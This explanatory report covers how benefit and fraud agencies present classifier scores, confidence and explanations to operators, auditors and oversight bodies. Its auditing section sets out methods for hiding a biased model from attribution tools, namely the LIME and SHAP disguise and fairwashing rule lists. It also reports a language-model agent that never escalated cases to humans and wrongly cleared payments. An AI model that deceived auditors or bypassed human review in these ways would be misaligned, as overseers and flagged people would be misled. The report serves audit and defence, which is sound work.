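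A well-designed random check sample addresses all of this. The agency picks cases at random and checks them fully, whatever their score, as the French family-benefits agency does every year. The checkers should not see the score or know whether the case was flagged. The agency should also keep drawing new cases so that some outcomes are always recent.

Such a sample has to be fairly large when errors are rare. If the agency checked 1,000 of the 94,150 unflagged claims, it would find one wrong claim on average. Even if it found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the classifier had missed no more than about 280 claims, and so had caught at least 76% of the wrong ones. The outcomes of flagged cases can't provide even this loose bound.

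### Automating only where the evidence is fresh

An agency that never checks unflagged claims has in effect automated their approval. Deng's framework sets a condition for doing so. It is designed for fraud teams that approve low-scoring payments automatically, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to analysts, and it works as follows:

1. The team sets a limit on errors, such as at most 2% fraud among automatically approved payments.
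2. It audits a random share of all payments, including those the system would otherwise handle alone.
3. It counts only audits whose outcomes have arrived, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
4. It adds an allowance for the age of this evidence, which is the fastest daily rise in risk the team is prepared to assume, multiplied by the average age in days.
5. It automates the action only if the total is within the limit. Otherwise, analysts review the payments.

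Deng gives an example from a public dataset of online payments. The team has 6,643 audits of payments that scored 0.0373 or less. These audits found 85 errors and are 15.21 days old on average. The upper bound is 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system approves 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones. Later data showed that 41 of the approved payments (1.48%) were fraudulent.

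This example uses an age allowance of zero. If the team had allowed for fraud rising by even 0.007 percentage points a day, it could not have approved payments up to this score. Across the whole test period, the team could automate 84.4% of payments with no allowance, but only 5.4% with an allowance of 0.05 percentage points a day.

More auditing doesn't always reduce analysts' workload. When outcomes arrived after three days, analysts had to review 27.0% of all payments at an audit rate of 5%. A rate of 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but at 30% the audits themselves raised the workload to 37.6%.

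The main difficulty is choosing the allowance. Deng proves that old outcomes and current scores can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about change. Deng compares two worlds with identical records so far. The payments the system is about to approve are all honest in one world and all fraudulent in the other. Any rule based on the records must produce the same decision in both.

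The team's allowance for changes in risk since the audits matters a lot. In one stress test, fraud was above the limit because risk had risen since the audits. A team that allowed for no change could wrongly permit automation up to 99.96% of the time, compared with at most 4.06% for a team that allowed for the true change. Deng found the datasets' own histories too sparse to suggest a useful allowance. The team therefore still has to guess, but the framework requires it to write the guess down, so an auditor can challenge it. Deng simulated the audits and delays on public data, so we don't know how real analysts would cope with the procedure.

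### Confidence on the operator's screen

An operator needs to know how often flags like this one have recently proved right. The overall hit rate is too crude for that. Suppose the agency divides its 5,850 flags into three bands by score:

| Band | Flags | Wrong claims found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 390 | 65% |
| Medium | 1,750 | 385 | 22% |
| Low | 3,500 | 125 | 3.6% |

The screen could read, "Low band. Of the last 500 closed cases, 18 involved wrongdoing." The flagged person could use the same information, since it shows that most people in her position have done nothing wrong.

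A count like this is also much less ambiguous than a bare percentage. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence displays. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the proportion of the answer that was correct or that came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

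*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people attach very different numbers to the same probability word. Even when they understand the word correctly, they may act on it differently than they would on a number. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Words or numbers?* (2026), Bodenberger and Thommes found that people valued fairly likely outcomes less when they were described in words than in numbers, even when they translated the words into the intended number. But numbers can suggest more precision than a system has, and people who are less comfortable with them may misread them, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). A named band with a count beside it gives the operator both a word and a number.

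The format of a confidence display may matter less than designers expect. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, with a confidence display, a source display or neither. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, and the type of confidence display made no significant difference. In earlier interviews, most people had preferred percentages, but percentages produced the least initial trust in the experiment. Participants judged a single screenshot and had nothing at stake, so caseworkers who see hundreds of flags may learn to use a display better.

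Whether the figure is right matters much more. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice marked as high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the stated confidence matched whether the advice was correct, but by only 2 points when it did not. The contrast was extreme by design, because the matching advice was always right when confidence was high and always wrong when it was low. Real confidence figures are never that reliable or that misleading.

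Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a more realistic error in stated confidence. People guessed where city photos came from with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each group saw an average stated confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points when that figure was 70%, by 6.5 when it was 60% and by 7.2 when it was 80%. Only 29% of people noticed that the AI was underconfident, and only 26% noticed that it was overconfident.

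In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback after each photo. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but they trusted the AI's correct advice less, and their results did not significantly improve. An agency that discovers its scores are too high should therefore correct them instead of adding a warning.

People may rely too little on an AI even when they are told its true track record. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better by copying it. More detail about uncertainty can also have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that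 marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with a language model more, while marking it on the relations within an answer made them check outside sources less.

Unlike most advice in these experiments, flags cast suspicion on someone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people short personal accounts, some about accidents or surgery that might support an insurance claim. A simulated lie detector rated each account on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and people then gave their own rating on the same scale. The higher the detector's confidence that an account was a lie, the further people moved from its verdict. The better of its two versions ranked a true account above a false one in 90% of random pairs, but people who had seen its verdicts did so in only 76%.

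The scale explains part of this, since an answer near the middle is always far from an extreme verdict. But the gap between people's judgments and the detector's verdict grew with the detector's confidence only when it flagged a lie, so people do seem reluctant to accuse. The participants were members of the public, and fraud analysts, whose job involves accusing people, may react differently. An agency still can't assume that a high confidence figure will make its staff accept a flag too readily, so it has to measure how they respond.

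The operator's screen should also show a warning when a case is unlike the training data. A 20% probability can mean that the classifier was trained on thousands of similar claims, a fifth of which were wrong. It can also be little more than a guess about a type of household that barely appeared in the data. For claims from such households, the band's past hit rate is a poor guide, and the operator should rely on the file.

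### Calibration curves for auditors

An auditor needs the whole calibration curve, the number of checked cases behind each point, and separate curves for different groups of people. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 claims a 20% chance of being wrong, and 200 turn out to be wrong, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. Working families made 800 of the claims, of which 184 (23%) are wrong. Students made the other 200, of which only 16 (8%) are wrong. The score greatly overstates the chance that a student's claim is wrong, and the overall curve doesn't show this.

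The auditor also needs the curves for successive periods. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data diverged from the training data. If the curve sinks below the diagonal from one quarter to the next, the scores have become too high, perhaps because wrong claims are now rarer. Below the threshold, the agency has to draw the curve from the random check sample because it has no other outcomes there.

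### Counts for oversight bodies

Senior decision-makers often receive much less than this. Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute studied how British intelligence analysts should present AI-based findings to senior officials. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a fictional election-security case that relied on a classifier.

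One proposal is to condense the technical evidence in stages. Analysts see error rates, hit rates and the share of true cases caught at different thresholds, along with the origin of the training data. They reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps them choose the standard words for probability and confidence in the final assessment. Officials who want more can ask for a technical annex or a briefing.

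The exercise showed why a single level of detail would not work. Some officials asked how the developers had trained and tested the model, while others felt they knew too little about AI to decide anything. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left the others out of parts of it. They all wanted more assurance than they usually ask of other intelligence. However, the study did not test whether the single rating leads to better decisions than the fuller figures.

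A rating such as "high confidence" may suit a minister who has to act on one assessment. It suits a court or parliamentary committee less well, because it could describe a system that misses few wrong claims but flags thousands of innocent people. An oversight body needs to know how many people the system flagged, how many cases reviewers confirmed and how many people they checked without finding a wrong claim.

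When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for review, it cited a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases had involved the wrong amount of benefit, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But the Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) used official figures to show that two-thirds of the claims flagged over the next three years were legitimate, and that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation.

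These figures imply that roughly 100,000 flags were right. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, put the cost of the pointless checks at about £4.4 million, or £22 per person. A committee that looked only at the money might consider this good value, but it might think differently if it looked at how many people were checked needlessly.

A lower rate of wrong claims could have caused such a fall even if the algorithm worked as well as before. For the invented classifier, which catches 90% of wrong claims and flags 5% of correct ones, the hit rate drops from two-thirds to one-third when the share of wrong claims falls from 10% to 2.7%. A committee also needs the results of a random check sample to estimate what share of all claims are wrong. A hit rate of one in three is impressive if that share is 3%, but barely better than picking claims at random if it is 30%.

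## What operators need and how explanations change their decisions

Unlike a parliamentary committee, which can consider thousands of flags at once, an operator reviews one case at a time while others wait, and must confirm the flag, dismiss it or pass it on within minutes.

### One file and ten minutes

The caseworker might review a claim from the invented agency's medium band, where 22% of flagged claims prove wrong. The screen lists a shared address as the main reason. If she looked up the address and confirmed that other claims use it, she would learn nothing new, because the classifier already counted the address when it computed the score. If she treated it as further evidence against the claimant, she would be counting it twice.

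She learns more from a fact that the classifier did not have. Suppose 80% of correct claims with a shared address come with a letter from a hostel or landlord, compared with 20% of wrong ones. Finding the letter divides the odds that the claim is wrong by four, which lowers the probability from 22% to 6.6%. Failing to find it multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 53%. After one phone call, she can either close the claim or justify investigating it.

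An explanation can help her choose that call. It should name the fact to check and the source of the record, because the flag would be wrong if the register had merged two flats into one address. It should include what would count against the flag, such as the letter. It should also list information the classifier didn't have, which often includes phone notes, scanned documents and anything that changed after the last data update. A list of indicators with their weights provides none of this except the indicators' names.

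People who have their own information about a case can sometimes catch a wrong score without an explanation of it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. A tool condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one risk score, but the workers also know what the caller said. For a time the tool displayed some miscalculated scores, and the workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones.

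### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts tested whether adding attributions to a score helps. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) gave them 1,300 payments to an online retailer, half of them fraudulent and all with scores in the range where the retailer's model was uncertain. The analysts first worked from the payment data alone, then also saw the model's score, and finally also saw an attribution listing the six largest contributions in red or green.

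They judged 62% of payments correctly with the data alone and 51% with the score, which is no better than chance. With attributions they reached 57% to 60%, depending on the method. Attributions seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost with the score, but their advantage over the score alone was not statistically significant. Even the drop from 62% to 51% was significant only by a loose standard (p = 0.08). The score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45.

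In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real job. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's actual review queue, and the analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague. The researchers measured lost revenue instead of accuracy. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the payment, and a blocked honest payment cost 0.8 times its value. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

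Each condition had 500 payments. Two of the conditions were placebos, in which the explanation showed randomly chosen indicators or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Escalated | Frauds caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 5.9% | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 2.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% |
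| Score and SHAP | 67.3 | 3.2% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 2.8% | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 2.6% | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| Score and random indicators | 56.3 | 1.2% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant indicators | 62.2 | 1.6% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

The score saved 28 seconds per payment, mostly through fewer escalations, because the researchers counted each one as ten extra minutes of work. The real attributions (SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) made the analysts slower than the score alone, with no significant change in lost revenue or any accuracy measure. Random indicators did about as well as real ones. But the analysts felt surer with real attributions, calling themselves certain of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

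Only three analysts took part, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. SHAP, the slowest attribution to use, was also the first they saw. The experiment tested only one format, a coloured list. In interviews afterwards, the analysts wanted to know other things, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions and whether the underlying information was accurate. They also wanted the screen rearranged so they could find the relevant details without reading the entire transaction.

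### When the model is wrong

Supporters of explanations often argue that reviewers who can see a model's reasons will notice bad ones. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read up to nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three possible causes was. Two cases had no AI predictions. Six had predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

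| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The biased model lowered it by eleven points, and heatmaps recovered only about two of those, a difference that was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

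The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model with an obvious bias. It predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To catch the error, they had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, then discount the prediction instead of finding their own justification for it. A benefits officer who reads "number of household members: 6" as the reason for a flag has to do the same two things, with less training in recognizing bad reasons.

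Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and expertise only partly protects people from it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public in judging tutoring sessions. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. Both figures were higher than in the group that saw no AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions also misled people when they came with written reasoning or highlighted passages. Tutors did significantly better than lay people with highlighting, but not with written reasoning alone.

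Explanations don't seem to help much on average, even when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

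*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People assisted by AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people working alone could spot fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, an agency may gain more by letting caseworkers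 phone claimants and open documents than by redesigning the explanation, because those checks can give caseworkers information the classifier lacks.

### Feedback and attention

These averages come mostly from experiments that gave participants little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in that meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice.

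When people got explanations but no feedback, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, although this estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. No experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the pattern. But it is plausible that feedback helps people use explanations, since a caseworker who never learns how her cases ended can't discover that "new bank account" usually means a divorce.

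Most caseworkers lack feedback on their decisions, but an agency can provide it by checking a random sample of cases and sending the results to the caseworkers who decided them.

Directing operators' attention to fewer facts may also help. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant for security staff who investigate alerts about possible computer intrusions. When it pointed them to the relevant features of an alert, they classified 86.5% of alerts correctly, compared with 65.4% without it, and took 142 seconds instead of 187. Accuracy improved most on false alarms, from 0% without the assistant to 53.8% with it.

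A version that also let people return to the full set of features was no better than having no assistant. Participants felt they were seeing two competing versions of the advice, and some followed the advice while others trusted their own reading of all the features. The reported statistics imply only about 13 participants, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Still, the result fits the fraud analysts' complaint that the attributions gave them more to read without indicating what they could skip.

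### Explanations that experts like

Reviewers' opinions of an explanation are much easier to collect than their error rates. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals with experience in areas such as virtual assets and compliance to compare two explanations of the same suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. One summarised the features of the transaction. The other traced the movement of money in writing and linked it to known laundering patterns and outside events. The professionals rated both explanations for two scenarios, using five-point scales for qualities such as trust, usefulness and clarity.

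The written account did best on every quality in the published results, but the reported p-values are inconsistent. The text gives p < 0.001 throughout, while the detailed results include values as high as 0.021. For trust in the second scenario, the results list 0.001 beside a t-value of 2.298, which corresponds to about p = 0.03 with 24 people.

A bigger problem is that nobody on the panel had to decide anything, so the ratings can't show whether the written account would help an investigator dismiss a false flag or only make her more comfortable confirming it. The fraud analysts had also reported more confidence with attributions that did not improve their work. They rated nonsense attributions much lower than real ones, but their decisions were about equally good with both.

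Evidence from daily use has a similar gap. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on one month in which three full-time analysts used a new system to find money mules, people who move criminal money through their accounts. A language model wrote a narrative for each alert. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the older rules to 302, and the share that proved productive rose from 61% to 89%. The analysts said the narratives reduced their mental effort and drew attention to red flags they might not normally monitor.

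That is a large improvement, but the detection model changed at the same time as the explanations, so the new model may account for all of it. And if the analysts' own verdicts determine which alerts count as productive, a persuasive narrative could raise that share without helping them catch any more mules.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In one of the worst known cases of reviewers working from a score alone, the Dutch tax administration began using a classifier in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The classifier's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff received no information about why an application had scored high.

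A reviewer in this position knows that something may be wrong but not what. She has to search the whole file, and the rules for the benefit were so complicated that a thorough search could often find a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Finding one seems to confirm the score, even if the error had nothing to do with the score. She also can't tell that nationality contributed to the file's selection. A ranked list, like the ones French benefit inspectors work from, has the same weakness if it comes without reasons.

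The administration often demanded repayment of the entire benefit over small errors. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, many with debts they could not pay, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The lack of reasons for the flags was only one cause of the harm. The harsh repayment rule would have ruined families whatever reviewers saw on the screen, and many parents came under suspicion through investigations of whole childminding agencies, not through the classifier. Reasons also would not have helped much if staff felt unable to dismiss a flag. But a reviewer who saw "not a Dutch national" among the reasons could have objected.

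A risk score can help even when it comes without reasons. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection, in which staff saw a score from 1 to 20 for some households and no score for others. Showing the score improved children's outcomes, although staff were given no reasons for it. They were deciding whether to investigate and still discussed each referral as usual, so the score added to what they already knew. The Dutch reviewers, by contrast, were examining a file that was already under suspicion because of its score. A score alone can help someone decide whether to investigate, but not what to look for or when to stop.

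### Naming the error in food-benefit reviews

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimated how much reviewers might gain from knowing what to look for. SNAP is the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits themselves if overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the money paid out. Many states therefore want experienced staff to check cases before payment, but cannot afford to check every case.

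He simulated three ways of directing these checks, using real records of errors from 2024:

- **Risk scores.** A model ranks cases by the chance of an error. Reviewers then search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income.
- **Specific flags.** A language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and names a possible discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip.
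- **Both.** Reviewers check the specific flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that began at or above the 6% limit, risk scores brought 25 below it, specific flags brought 19 below it, and the combination of the two brought 26 below it. In the typical jurisdiction where both methods worked, reviews based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as reviews based on the combination.

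No such language model was tested on real case files, and much of the advantage follows from the assumptions. The simulation assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes for a specific flag, that 80% of flags are real, and that she corrects 80% of the real ones, so she fixes about 7.7 errors an hour. It also assumes that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so she would have only three successful searches an hour even if every part she searched contained an error. Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time, and the combination still cost less in most places.

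Specific flags can miss an error when a household never submits a payslip, because there is no payslip to contradict the rest of the case. In the simulation, flags alone quickly brought California's error rate below 6%, but in Massachusetts the detectable errors ran out before the rate fell that far. Varying which errors the AI could detect changed the number of successful jurisdictions from 14 to 27. The combination doesn't fully solve this problem, since the simulated reviewers never search a flagged case for other errors.

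The simulation also leaves out over-reliance. In it, a false flag wastes five minutes of a reviewer's time but never leads her to "correct" a payment that was right. The experiments with clinicians and tutors suggest that some reviewers would make that mistake. An agency that tries this approach should therefore count new errors as well as corrected ones, and the households that had to send in extra documents unnecessarily.

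### Designing the reviewer's screen

An agency has to choose whether to show a score, reasons or both. The score made fraud analysts faster and more willing to decide without a senior colleague. In the earlier experiment, it also made them less accurate. Neither experiment tested reasons without a score, so we can't tell from them whether the analysts would have done better that way. One compromise is to order the queue by score but show the caseworker only the score band, its recent hit rate and one or two facts to check, because a precise number can seem to settle the case.

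In another design, she records her own judgement before she sees the flag's reasons. This is at best a partial cure for over-reliance. In *The explanation makes sense*, the experiment with news articles described earlier, people gave their own label first and still moved towards wrong suggestions. The design is also slow, because she has to read the file without help. How well it protects against over-reliance depends on what she can know independently. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could know a lot, but a clerk who sees only the classifier's own data would know little.

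Recording a first judgement also lets the agency count how often a flag changed someone's mind and, where it later learns the truth, how often the change was for the better. Recording it in a random few per cent of cases would give most of that information with a small part of the work.

The screen should also show facts that favour the person flagged. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that fraud examiners under pressure tend to rely too much on risk scores and to favour familiar fraud patterns. A screen that lists only incriminating facts makes both habits worse. Green bars in an attribution help little, because they show only what lowered the score, which the score already reflects. The hostel letter matters more because the classifier did not have it.

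Facts that suggest innocence can also mislead. Whenever Sharma's language-model agent overruled the classifier, it cleared a payment because the payment resembled a legitimate one, and it was usually wrong. The screen should show a fact only if it distinguishes honest cases from dishonest ones, whether it suggests guilt or innocence.

Sharma's agent could also have escalated a case to a person, but it never did in 60 investigations. He then tried a rule that sent a case to human review if the agent disagreed with a fairly decisive score. The rule selected two cases, and the agent was wrong about both. He devised the rule after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence, but an agency could try something similar with people. If a caseworker dismisses a high-band flag or confirms a low-band one, a colleague who has not seen her decision could read the file. The rule has to cover both, because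 if only dismissals led to a second reading, caseworkers could clear the queue more easily by confirming flags.

### Should operators see the exact weights?

Institutions have two good reasons to keep the exact weights from operators. A large agency may have thousands of caseworkers, and one careless or corrupt employee could leak the list. Knowing the weights can also make reviews mechanical. A caseworker who knows that a shared address adds 1.5 and a round income adds 0.4 may only check that those details are correct, and stop looking for a letter that would explain them. Dupont and colleagues advise giving analysts of asset-freezing alerts only the shallowest level of explanation, which would avoid both problems.

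Staff can't correct errors they can't see, and if no one explains a system to them, they tend to make up their own explanation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on the Allegheny County hotline in which call screeners had received very little information about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and they made a shared "game" of working it out. When an agency keeps the indicators secret, staff still form theories about them, which may be wrong and which nobody checks.

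The errors an operator can spot rarely depend on how the model weights its indicators. To find that a register has merged two flats, she needs the indicator, the value recorded for this claimant and the source of the record. To object to the use of nationality, she only needs to know that it is an indicator. She can't tell from one file whether a shared address should have a weight of 1.5 or 0.9, because that depends on thousands of claims. Trying to judge the weight might even mislead her, because retraining the model can shift weight between overlapping indicators.

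A caseworker therefore needs to know the indicators but has little need for their weights. EU law already requires that staff who review flagged air passengers have objective criteria to work from. Leaks remain a risk, because the names of the indicators are also useful to fraudsters, and anyone who reviews flags for a year will learn most of them anyway. An agency can limit the damage by showing each caseworker the reasons only for her own cases and logging who opens which file. It also needs a way for caseworkers to report an indicator that keeps producing false flags, and someone with access to the weights who must respond to those reports.

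## What auditors need to test a model and its explanations

A caseworker can report an indicator that keeps producing false flags, but she sees only her own cases and the reasons the agency's software shows her. An auditor must check whether those reasons are true and whether the system treats everyone lawfully, including people it never flagged.

The institution may not want the auditor to find problems. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A bank that explains a flag to its own analyst wants her to get the case right, but it has little to gain from giving an auditor an explanation that reveals discrimination.

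### Picking a convenient explanation

An institution can often choose among many correct explanations of one flag. In a standard dataset of German loan applicants with 20 indicators, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that having several to choose from makes it easy to avoid mentioning sensitive attributes such as gender.

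Attributions can also look sensible while revealing very little about the model. Bordt and colleagues trained one breast-cancer classifier properly, to 96% accuracy, and another on random labels. Their SHAP attributions were hard to tell apart. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, under a class of methods that includes Shapley attributions, an indicator can receive the same attribution in models that behave very differently. An auditor who sees only the attribution may therefore be unable to tell whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score.

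### Making a biased model look harmless

An institution can also deceive the explanation software itself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two common attribution programs, which explain a decision by altering some details of the case and observing how the model's answer changes. Because many of the altered cases are unlike real ones, a classifier can learn to recognise them. The disguised system works as follows:

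1. A detector judges whether an incoming case is real or artificial.
2. If the case is real, the biased model decides it.
3. If the case is artificial, a harmless model answers instead.

In a test on American court data, the biased model labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. After Slack and colleagues added the disguise, LIME ranked a meaningless, made-up indicator as the main reason for the label of every defendant in the test data, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. On data about crime rates and loans, the disguise kept race or gender out of first place in at least 85% of cases.

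The attack has weaknesses. The systems built to fool SHAP reproduced only 75% to 91% of the biased model's decisions, and those built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The researchers did not test the exact version of SHAP for tree models. An auditor could also have exposed the bias much more simply by counting the high-risk labels by race in real cases, since almost all of them would have been in one group.

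A company can also leave its model unchanged and publish a misleading summary of it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company whose customers complain of discrimination. Its model is too complex to read, so the company offers a short list of if-then rules that gives mostly the same answers. The paper's program, LaundryML, searches for lists that agree with the model as often as possible but treat two groups more equally than the model does.

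A model trained on American census data predicted who earned more than 50,000 dollars, and the share of people it predicted would do so differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. One rule list that a program wrote to explain the model matched 90.8% of its decisions but showed a gap of only 5.8 points, and gender dropped from the second most important attribute to the last. The program also wrote individual explanations for 2,634 women with a negative prediction. For each woman, it found a rule list that matched the model's answer and showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

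An auditor who has the decisions themselves can look for the source of the missing 7.2 points in the 9.2% of decisions on which the list and the model disagree, since the gap can come only from those cases. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* describes a related check, which compares how closely a summary matches the model for different groups. Some difference between groups is inevitable, however, and no method can rule out fairwashing completely.

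Later research suggests that detection is difficult. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a fairwashed summary can fit new cases and even other models. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible when the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. But *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and tested a measure called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. The models in that test based every decision on one protected attribute, and a subtler bias would be harder to catch.

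### Checking reasons against decisions

Someone without access to the model can still compare its explanations with its decisions. In the invented benefit model with three indicators, if the agency explains a flag by "a new bank account and a shared address", an auditor can look up other claims that have both. About 500 in every 100,000 claims do, if the indicators are independent. The model flags only about 150 of them, the ones that also declare a round income, so the stated reason is incomplete.

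This check works because the reason applies to hundreds of claims. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases each explanation covers. That share can be tiny. In a simple example with d indicators, a linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover at most 3<sup>1−d</sup> of all cases. With 20 indicators, that is less than one case in a billion, and no benefit agency has a billion claims.

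Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders may be able to check rule-like explanations of simple tables. Shapley attributions do not fit their definition, because it is unclear which other cases an attribution is supposed to cover. They conclude that an auditor of a complex system needs access to the model.

### What each form of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
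|---|---|---|
| Documents | The system's purpose, what it predicts, its listed indicators, who chose the threshold | Whether the running system matches the description |
| Decision logs | How many people it flagged, from which groups, and what operators did | Why it flagged them, and what it missed |
| Queries | How the result changes when one detail of a case changes | Behaviour on cases nobody thought to try |
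| Training and outcome data | Whether past cases were a fair basis for learning, how often flags prove right and, with a random check sample, what the model misses | How the model uses the data |
| Code and weights | The exact calculation, including any disguise | Whether the system predicts the right thing |

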